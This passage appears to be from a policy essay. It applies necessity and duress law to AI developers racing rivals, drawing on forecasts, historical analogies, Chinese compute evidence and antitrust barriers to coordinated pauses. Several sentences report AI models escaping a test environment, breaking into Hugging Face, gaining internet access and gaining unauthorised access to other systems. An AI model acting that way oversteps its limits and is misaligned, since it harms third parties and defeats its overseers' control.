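In November 2026, several forecasters said they expected very powerful AI much sooner than they had before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Roughly, this means that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

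The main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%.

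These forecasts seem to strengthen the appeal to rivals. Suppose an American company builds a superhuman AI researcher in mid-2027 and Chinese companies are six to nine months behind, as Sacks estimated in June. China would then have one by early 2028. A developer could say that it has about a year to act, and that the threat is no longer a vague fear about the 2030s.

But on the same dates, the American developer's own system arrives six to nine months before the Chinese one. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI further would put humanity in an extremely bad position. The nearest danger is therefore from the American system. METR's estimate is about Anthropic, so it is at best indirect evidence of how fast anyone in China is moving.

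The two dangers are connected. Lifland and his colleagues think that if an American company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the model itself. Racing would then bring the Chinese system sooner. They conclude that the industry should pause or slow down substantially, and that an international agreement should follow. Someone who thinks China could build such a system without stolen work, or that an agreement is hopeless, can accept their dates and still want to race.

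The forecast dates are too uncertain for a developer to say with any confidence that a six-month delay would be fatal. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved one forecaster's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The methods in the November forecast gave dates for the superhuman researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. That spread of about sixteen months is roughly twice the lead that Sacks thought the United States had.

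The forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that even most AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, but only a little. Powerful AI may well be close, which would establish the first of the four steps, but the forecasts are little evidence of whether China would use a lead to dominate anyone.

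### The closing window

The best argument for treating a rival's AI as an imminent threat is that, even if the harm is years away, the developer, like Robinson's crew, must act now, while it still can. If the first country to automate AI research pulls steadily further ahead, a few months in 2027 might permanently settle who leads, and a democracy that waited for proof of Chinese intentions would get it too late.

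This argument is reasonable in form, and defenders of the strict reading of imminence have no good answer to it. But the crew know that their ship is leaking, and turning back is plainly safer than going on, whereas the developer is unsure whether the threat is real, and racing might itself cause a catastrophe. If AI is about to take over AI research, the chance to agree on limits before that happens is also closing, and racing uses up the time left to reach an agreement.

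Each side's window for acting first also looks like a threat to the other. By the German foreign minister's later account, Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Russia was rearming partly because it feared Germany. When German troops entered Belgium that August, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told parliament that Germany was acting in self-defence and that "necessity knows no law." The United Nations commentary on Article 25 calls the occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg perhaps the classic abuse of the plea of necessity.

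In the same way, American haste gives China a reason to hurry, and China's hurry then seems to confirm that the window is closing. A test that lets each side act on its own last chance would allow both to hurry, even if both would be safer waiting. The test would therefore also have to require that the window is closing for reasons other than a country's own haste, which is hard for the country in the lead to show.

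A rival's unfinished AI would probably be an imminent threat, on any reading of "imminent" except Webster's, if American intelligence learned that a Chinese laboratory was three months from finishing a system, that the government had ordered the laboratory to use it to disable other countries' weapons, and that Beijing had refused every offer of talks. Speeding up AI development for a short time might then be a defensible response if it had a good chance of working.

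An imminent threat would not justify years of racing. The trial judge in the hijacking case said he had never understood how the men could justify keeping control of the plane after it landed in Cyprus to refuel, but the Court of Appeal left that question open. A developer that once had good reason to hurry would likewise need to show, before training each new model, that the emergency was still going on.

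## Mistaken and self-serving beliefs about rivals

A developer may race against a danger that does not exist. Suppose an American company skips six months of testing because it believes that a Chinese laboratory is about to build superintelligence. Criminals use the model to shut down hospitals, 300 people die, and the Chinese laboratory turns out to have been three years behind. If the company pleaded necessity, it would be raising a putative defence, which is one based on the defendant's mistaken belief about the facts. Courts accept many such defences, but they usually care how the defendant formed that belief.

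### When the law forgives a mistake

In 2000, Afghan opponents of the Taliban hijacked an airliner, which ended up in England. They later pleaded duress. According to the Law Gazette's *Defence of duress*, the judge at their retrial told the jury that the threat had to have been real. In *R v Safi* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that a reasonable belief in a threat was enough.

For a defence of duress, English law requires the defendant's belief in the threat to be both genuine and reasonable. In *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), a burglar said that a man who boasted of three murders had threatened his family. The trial judge asked jurors only whether the burglar "genuinely believed" the threats, "rightly or wrongly". In the House of Lords, Lord Bingham said the belief also had to be reasonable. He was following *Regina v Graham (Paul)* (1981), in which Lord Lane wanted an objective test as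 a matter of public policy. English self-defence law is more lenient, since an honest belief in an attack is enough even if it is unreasonable.

American states that follow the *Model Penal Code* judge a justification by what the defendant honestly believed. A reckless or negligent mistake removes the justification only for crimes that require no more than that level of fault. Under the Code, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed one. In both cases, the lapse must be a gross deviation from proper conduct.

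Suppose the company in the example met the other conditions of necessity. If its leaders never thought to check the story about the Chinese laboratory, they might be guilty of negligent homicide but not of manslaughter, which requires recklessness. If they knew the story came from one unreliable source and went ahead anyway, they might be guilty of manslaughter too. If they checked it carefully and were still wrong, they would have a defence to both charges.

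### Whether a reasonable mistake makes the act right

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake justifies an act or only excuses it. Suppose an actor rehearses a robbery in a dark street with a rubber knife, and a passer-by reasonably takes him for a robber and attacks him. If her attack is justified, it seems he may not fight back, even though he has threatened nobody. George Fletcher holds that two people in such a conflict cannot both be justified (his "incompatibility thesis"), and he therefore regards the passer-by as excused.

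Russell Christopher's *Mistake of fact in the objective theory of justification* sets out the main reply, which is Kent Greenawalt's. He argued that people can misjudge the facts and still behave admirably, and that admirable conduct is not wrong, so it must be justified. Paul Robinson answered that such examples involve only putative justifications. *The Role of Reasonableness in Self-Defence* sides with Greenawalt, arguing that the excuse view gives counter-intuitive results when the mistaken person is defending somebody else. This argument has some appeal, because it is odd to say that a police officer needs an excuse for shooting an apparent gunman to protect a stranger when she has done what her training requires.

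The excuse view seems to fit racing better. A developer can only go by its evidence when deciding what to do, so in that sense a reasonable belief is all that anyone can ask of it. But the people it endangers have done nothing to lose their protection, and its good evidence gives them no reason to accept the risk. The excuse view also avoids the awkward result that an American and a Chinese laboratory would both be justified in racing if each believed, reasonably but wrongly, that the other was about to take over the world.

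The company's defence in the example fails on either view if its belief was unreasonable. Two episodes from the last century show how fears of a rival that were reasonable at first can persist after the evidence for them is gone.

### The German bomb

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb had good reason to fear a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using his.

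Rotblat had doubts after he reached Los Alamos in early 1944. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, even with all their resources, and inferred that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. Yet he kept working because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut" (quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*). Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

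In the obituary *Retrospective*, John Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once the German danger had passed. Nearly everyone else stayed. The most common reason colleagues gave Rotblat was curiosity about whether the calculations would turn out right. Some thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work.

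Fear of Germany could support a putative defence until about the end of 1944, but Manhattan Project scientists who stayed after that needed another. Saving lives in the war with Japan might have been a good defence, though it required different evidence. Curiosity was not a defence. Some scientists may not have known that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and security officers told Rotblat not to discuss his reasons for leaving. But the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, so even a sincere fear of Germany may not have been what kept them working.

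### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile, and it launched two satellites soon afterwards. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to a 1957 American estimate, which suggested that the Soviet programme might be on a "crash" basis.

By 1960, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were alarming. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the Army and Navy had expected the Soviets to have 50 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. The Air Force had forecast 700 for mid-1963. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap and sped up American missile programmes soon after he took office.

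Better intelligence, much of it from spy satellites, then refuted the forecasts. In September 1961 American analysts estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers from which they could hit the United States (US State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force's forecast had been at least eight times too high and the CIA's at least six times. The Air Force's intelligence chief still dissented, putting the number at about 50.

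The forecasts had followed each service's interests fairly closely. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large missile programme, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't show that anyone lied, because the evidence was thin and Soviet propaganda was designed to create an impression of strength. The Soviets also had some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and the Americans had been about right on these. The Soviet threat was real, but the Americans had greatly overestimated the particular danger they cited as a reason to hurry.

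### What the evidence shows about China

China is far behind the United States in computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, uses satellite photographs to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. It estimates the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then uses that to estimate the number of chips. By this estimate, the working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the highest would be about 12% of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published in September, estimates Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth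 of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report based on one in the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about a million H100s this year, about twelve times what Horinger has, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast may already be too high, because in November Washington moved to restrict rented chips, smuggled chips and the use of American models' outputs for training (Parekh, 2026, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead*). In the longer run, China's rapid expansion of its electricity supply could help it catch up (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*).

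Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the hardware would suggest. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the best models at 2.7%. Qi also quotes JPMorgan's view that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, came close to the best American models this summer. But models with similar average scores can still differ widely on the hardest tasks, and Parekh estimates that the American lead has grown from between three and six months to nine.

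Huawei has become central to China's AI effort as American chips grow harder to get, according to Parekh. It is less clear how well Huawei's chips can replace American ones. In August, Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examined whether DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had trained its V4 model on Huawei chips. It left open how close China was to training the most capable models entirely on Chinese hardware.

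China's intentions are harder to determine. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argued that the idea of the United States and China racing to dominate the world started out as a fiction and in important ways still is one. In the same passage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he added that the real race to build AI with general human abilities is mostly between American companies.

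Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, written by one of his co-authors, supports this with evidence from Chinese policy. China's main AI plan doesn't mention general AI or superintelligence, and Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build general AI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 refers to exploring "development paths" towards it. That plan came out after Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper and may be a small sign of change.

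Chinese officials deny that they want a race. In September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Such statements are weak evidence, because a government that was racing in secret would make them too. In Qi's article, Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, says that Americans assume others "will do to them what they would do to others." But in the same article Ma Jihua, an industry expert, dismisses the American talk of slowing down as a way to keep China behind. Ma assumes the worst about a rival's motives, much as Zhou accuses the Americans of doing.

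The evidence makes it reasonable to believe that Chinese companies could match today's best American models within a year. It gives much less support to the belief that China is about to pull decisively ahead, or that its government is trying to build superintelligence first. A follower that relies on copying may also find it hard to overtake the leader. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, makes this point about rivals in general in *Principles for the AGI Race*.

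### How self-interest bends a belief

People can hold self-serving beliefs without lying. In "Explaining Bargaining Impasse" (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe an experiment in which pairs of students read the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and then tried to settle it. Of the pairs who knew which side they were on before reading, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who found out only after reading. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence, not just how hard they bargained.

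A developer that reads about China already has a stake in the conclusion. If it wants to hurry, it can cite the 2.7% gap between models and leave out the much larger gap in chips. A company that wants to delay a launch could do the opposite. Even if both figures are accurate, a board that saw only one could sincerely reach the wrong conclusion.

Developers may also assume the worst of their rivals and the best of themselves. In his September essay, Amodei credited American companies with "carefully preventing" the risks that he expected Chinese projects to run. Yet Chen reports that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Bauschard also finds that Amodei contradicts himself in the essay by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that in China it will obey the state.

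A small bias of this kind can be the only reason racing seems justified. In the worked example, the developer's risk was 10% and its rival's was 20%, and racing cut the total risk by five percentage points unless the rival would have slowed down without competition. If the developer had misjudged each risk by just five points, and the true figure were 15% for both, racing would not reduce the total risk at all. It would increase the risk if the rival would have been more careful without competition.

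Some beliefs are also hard to change with evidence. In *People will try to make ASI*, the blogger awestover predicts that developers will treat most signs of danger in AI as reasons to go faster, because the danger shows how bad it would be if someone else got there first. If developers also treat reassuring results as a reason to go faster, few test results will persuade them to slow down.

A professed belief is no defence if the person does not hold it. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch." If the official was right, the belief was not genuine and would fail the first half of the English test. But Altman may have believed it, in which case a court would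 ask what evidence he had.

But a self-serving belief can still be true. The Air Force gained from fear of Soviet missiles, and the Soviets did later build a great many. Critics of the race may have interests too, such as grants or reputations that depend on their being right. Self-interest is a reason to check a belief more carefully, and a developer that knows of its own self-interest but doesn't check looks negligent at best.

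### What a reasonable believer would do

Saunders suggests several precautions for anyone who thinks they must race, including tracking the rival's actual progress so as not to "race your own shadow". For China, he would rely on people who follow the actual construction of data centres. Cottier and Bye's work shows that outsiders can follow much of this construction with commercial photographs, and governments have better ones.

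Another precaution is for a company to write down in advance what would make it stop. It could say, for example, that it would restore its full testing schedule if the best Chinese model fell more than nine months behind, or if no Chinese site had reached a fifth of the capacity of the largest American one by the end of 2027. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them before the results come in. Rotblat seems to have had such a condition in mind, which may be partly why he could act on the news from Germany.

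Saunders also wants people with no money or power at stake to review the case. Reviewers need access to the evidence and the freedom to disagree, but even those independent of the company can be biased. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet strength. Most of the panel already thought the agency was too complacent, and several of their more alarming claims turned out to be exaggerated. A good review of China's AI effort would include people who doubt that there is a race, as well as people who fear China.

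Looking for contrary evidence can help even without outsiders. In another of the experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein describe, some pairs of students had to list the weaknesses of their own cases before bargaining. Only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the other pairs. A developer could ask a few of its best analysts to write the strongest case that China is not close, and give it to the board along with the usual briefing. This would cost very little compared with a training run.

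### Waiting for proof about a secretive rival

Officials may reply that all this suits a court better than a government, which cannot wait for proof about a rival that hides what it is doing. They have some historical support. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949. The Soviets later ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. AI may be even easier to hide than either, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it the way they count planes or missiles.

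The reply is right that a government may act without proof. The law, too, requires only a belief that is reasonable on the available evidence, and Rotblat was probably reasonable to keep working in 1944 while he still feared that Germany might find a shortcut to the bomb. But secrecy also limits what anyone can claim to know. If the United States cannot tell how far China has got, it cannot tell that China is about to win, and it knows no more about how careful Chinese developers would be. It would be odd to assume the worst about China wherever evidence is missing while assuming that American safety work will succeed.

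While China remains secretive, how far a government may act on its suspicions depends on who would be harmed if they are wrong. Suspicion alone can justify spending more on intelligence or guarding American models against theft, since neither puts the public in much danger. A government needs better evidence to justify skipping safety tests on a system that might kill people who have no part in the rivalry. A government that relied on Chinese secrecy to justify racing would also have to say what discovery would change its mind, because the secrecy may last for decades.

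## Whether developers have a way out, and the duty to seek coordination

Duress and necessity both fail as defences if there was a reasonable, less harmful way to escape the danger, so a developer may have good reasons to fear its rivals and still have no defence for racing. AI companies say none of them can safely slow down alone. Even if that is true, they might be able to slow down together, or get governments to slow all of them down.

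### How hard people must try to escape

After a fight in a Salford pub in 1969, a man called Wright went on trial for wounding. The main prosecution witnesses were Linda Hudson, 17, and Elaine Taylor, 19. A group of men, including one with a reputation for violence, warned Hudson that they would cut her up if she told on Wright, and she passed the warning on to Taylor. At the trial, both women saw the violent man in the public gallery and lied. When they were later tried for perjury, the judge told the jury that duress was no defence, because nobody could have carried out the threat in a courtroom with police present.

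In *R v Hudson and Taylor* (1971), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales quashed two girls' perjury convictions because the men who had threatened them could have attacked them in the street that same night. The prosecution argued that the girls should have asked the police for protection, but the judges replied that this ignored whether the police could actually have protected them. A defendant loses the defence only by passing up an opportunity that was "reasonably open to him", and the jury should consider the defendant's age, the circumstances and the risks of taking it. Lord Bingham thought this too generous. In *R v Hasan* (2005), he could not accept that a witness in court has no chance to avoid giving in to a threat that can't be carried out there and then.

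American courts ask much the same question. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Contento-Pachon* (1984) concerned a taxi driver from Bogotá. A drug trafficker threatened to kill his wife and three-year-old child, so he swallowed 129 balloons of cocaine and flew to Los Angeles. He said he had not gone to the police because he believed traffickers paid them off. The trial judge kept the duress defence from the jury, reasoning that the driver could have gone to the police anyway or fled. Two of the three appeal judges disagreed, saying a jury might find that neither reporting the threat to corrupt police nor uprooting his family was a reasonable way to escape. The third judge pointed out that the driver had often been out of the traffickers' sight in the weeks before the flight.

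The driver also agreed to an X-ray at customs, which he said was his first chance to cooperate without alerting the person watching him. By contrast, the defendant in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Davalos* (2003) drove a van of marijuana to the border and waited more than five hours after reaching the border patrol before mentioning duress, and he lost.

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prisoners who plead duress or necessity as a defense to escape must offer evidence that they made a genuine effort to surrender once the pressure had lost its force. The four prisoners in the case had escaped from the District of Columbia jail and stayed free for between one and three and a half months. They blamed fires and violence in the jail, but offered no evidence that they had tried to surrender.

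It is fair to expect more of a developer than of a frightened teenager, and the consequences of escaping also count differently. The taxi driver was trying to protect his family, and going to the police might have got them killed. To justify refusing a way out, a developer that claims to be protecting the public has to show that taking it would leave the public in more danger, not merely that shareholders would lose money.

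### What the slowdown plans of 2026 required

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI down deliberately. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki, and that the statement, which was not binding, asked no company to slow down at the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* adds that the signatories blamed "intense competitive pressure" and that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

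A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, 2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI chose when each pause started and ended, and the pauses did not bind any other company.

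In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that others could check whether the companies were keeping their promises. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with such evaluators, but the proposal bound nobody to the other two.

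The White House also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called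 it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A company could keep all these commitments and still race to build AI.

On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law. In the summary by Parekh, they would require companies to:

1. assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model (one of the most capable) or to use it internally;
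2. submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block both training and release;
3. admit embedded evaluators;
4. wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one;
5. hold back models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities.

Besides these proposals, Anthropic announced steps of its own. It postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though the model may do safety and security work in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that it had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei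 called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that later that day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

### What a company can do by itself

Any company can stop, though it would lose most of its revenue and perhaps go out of business. The more serious objection is that stopping might not help. Anthropic has argued that if it paused alone, someone else would become the front-runner. In the worked example, a developer that drops out lowers the risk only if its rival then becomes much more careful. So stopping alone may not let a developer escape the danger it says it fears. It would still end the developer's own contribution to that danger, which might be reason enough on Williams's view of George the chemist.

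A leader can also slow down without giving up its lead. In November Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By his account, they are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. Anthropic's delay therefore risks far more of its lead over OpenAI or Google than of its lead over China, although Amodei mainly cites China when he explains why AI development must not stop.

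The delay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend, but it counts against the idea that investors will punish any delay.

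Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everybody. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) takes the gap as a sign of the pressure on companies to keep up. That is probably right, but it does not show that 14 days was the longest Anthropic could have waited. The company delayed its next model by six weeks, so it could presumably have waited 20 or 30 days. If it wants to plead that it could not have gone slower, it should explain why.

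A third possibility is a conditional promise. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer that makes such a promise gives up nothing until others accept it, and no one falls behind if everyone stops. But three companies that each promise to stop once the other two have stopped will all keep going. The promise works better if each agrees to stop on the same date once all three have signed. It also needs terms, and Anthropic itself says that a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

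A company can also join a rival. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AI with general human abilities before OpenAI did. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Based on the November forecasts described earlier, some project may be close to meeting that condition, though it is unclear from them which one.

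The clause is unusual in treating a rival's lead as a reason to stop competing. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, for example, one fewer company would be racing, and the combined company could have a longer lead over China, giving it more time for testing. But OpenAI's investors would have to accept the end of its independence, competition authorities might object to a merger, and one company would hold a great deal of power. OpenAI would also have a say in whether a rival qualified, and companies rarely conclude that a competitor is more careful than they are. The clause would be more useful if OpenAI let an outside body decide when its conditions had been met.

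### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Companies that are each afraid to slow down first could agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law may forbid this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and courts condemn the most harmful kinds "per se", meaning without hearing a justification. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that these usually include agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell new products.

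In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Outsiders or the developer would test a model for dangerous abilities. If it failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had investigated and dealt with the danger. Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

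- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, they have a better defence than under a joint agreement. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, a court might condemn it per se.

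Notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work, but they are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead allows that a court might treat AI companies more leniently, because the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company could spend years in court finding out, and would owe three times the damage if it lost.

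The worry has some basis in practice. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, and Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

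Altman is right about most safety work, because a company needs no waiver to test its models for longer, admit evaluators or delay its own training. Amodei's request for a waiver makes sense for a joint promise to stop training, which Felstead thinks is most likely to break the law. Even a public offer to stop could lead to legal action. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for telling analysts on a call the terms on which it would end a price war with its only major competitor.

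But antitrust law prohibits only some forms of coordination. Since a 1961 case between railways and truckers, the Supreme Court has generally allowed competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. If Congress required all developers to pause, obeying would not be a conspiracy, as Felstead notes. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would sue over a planned agreement. A favourable answer would not stop private plaintiffs or the states from suing, but companies would lose little by asking.

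Developers who plead necessity argue that the danger from rivals is great enough to justify putting billions of lives at risk. The same danger should presumably justify risking an antitrust fine. A developer that really believed only a joint pause could prevent a catastrophe might sign one and fight the case. That could be too much to ask of a company's lawyers, but a developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for racing should at least have tried the lawful ways to coordinate.

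### Regulation and a treaty

If a law applied to every American developer, no company would have to trust the others or fall behind them, and antitrust law would no longer be an obstacle. Developers can ask for such a law at much less risk than the taxi driver would have run by going to the police in Bogotá.

Developers might object that the government, which plays the role of the police here, will not step in. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled. The Court of Appeal's remark about police who could not have protected Hudson and Taylor helps developers here. But Stanton adds that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, even if the White House remains unenthusiastic. The government has also shown that it can hold models back when it wants to. Nolan reported in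 July that it had used export controls to suspend Anthropic's best models for several weeks and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Some critics suspect the companies' motives. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep competitors out. This could well happen, since a rule that costs each developer $100 million a year would hurt a start-up far more than Anthropic. But a rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still protect the public. Amodei's rules would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which counts against the charge. So does his wish for federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", because a company that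 only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to invite states to regulate it more strictly.

An American law would not bind China, so a full answer to the strategic version of the appeal to rivals would need a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with regulation at home may be good, although the group's scenario for slowing AI worldwide put international coordination first. Starting at home would let inspectors learn how to check a slowdown there before anyone had to negotiate over foreign data centres.

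Countries sometimes hold back before they have a treaty, which can take years to negotiate. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on banning nuclear tests in 1958 and signed a partial ban only in 1963. But all three stopped testing without a treaty in late 1958, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961. The moratorium was fragile, but it lasted nearly three years even though the governments trusted each other very little. Only governments can make such an arrangement for AI, but a company can support it, for instance by letting inspectors practise on its data centres.

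### What a sincere effort involves

The *Bailey* test, which requires an escaped prisoner to make a genuine effort to return to jail and not just say he wanted to, is a reasonable standard for developers too. A developer does not meet it by saying that it would welcome a slowdown.

Suppose one company announces that it will train no larger model for 90 days from 1 March if its two main competitors do the same. It has cleared the terms with the Justice Department, and evaluators already working in its data centres can confirm whether it has stopped. A second company says that it supports a global conversation about pacing. If competitors refuse to coordinate, the first company has a much better claim than the second that it had no way out, because it offered them specific terms that they could accept and a way to check that it was complying.

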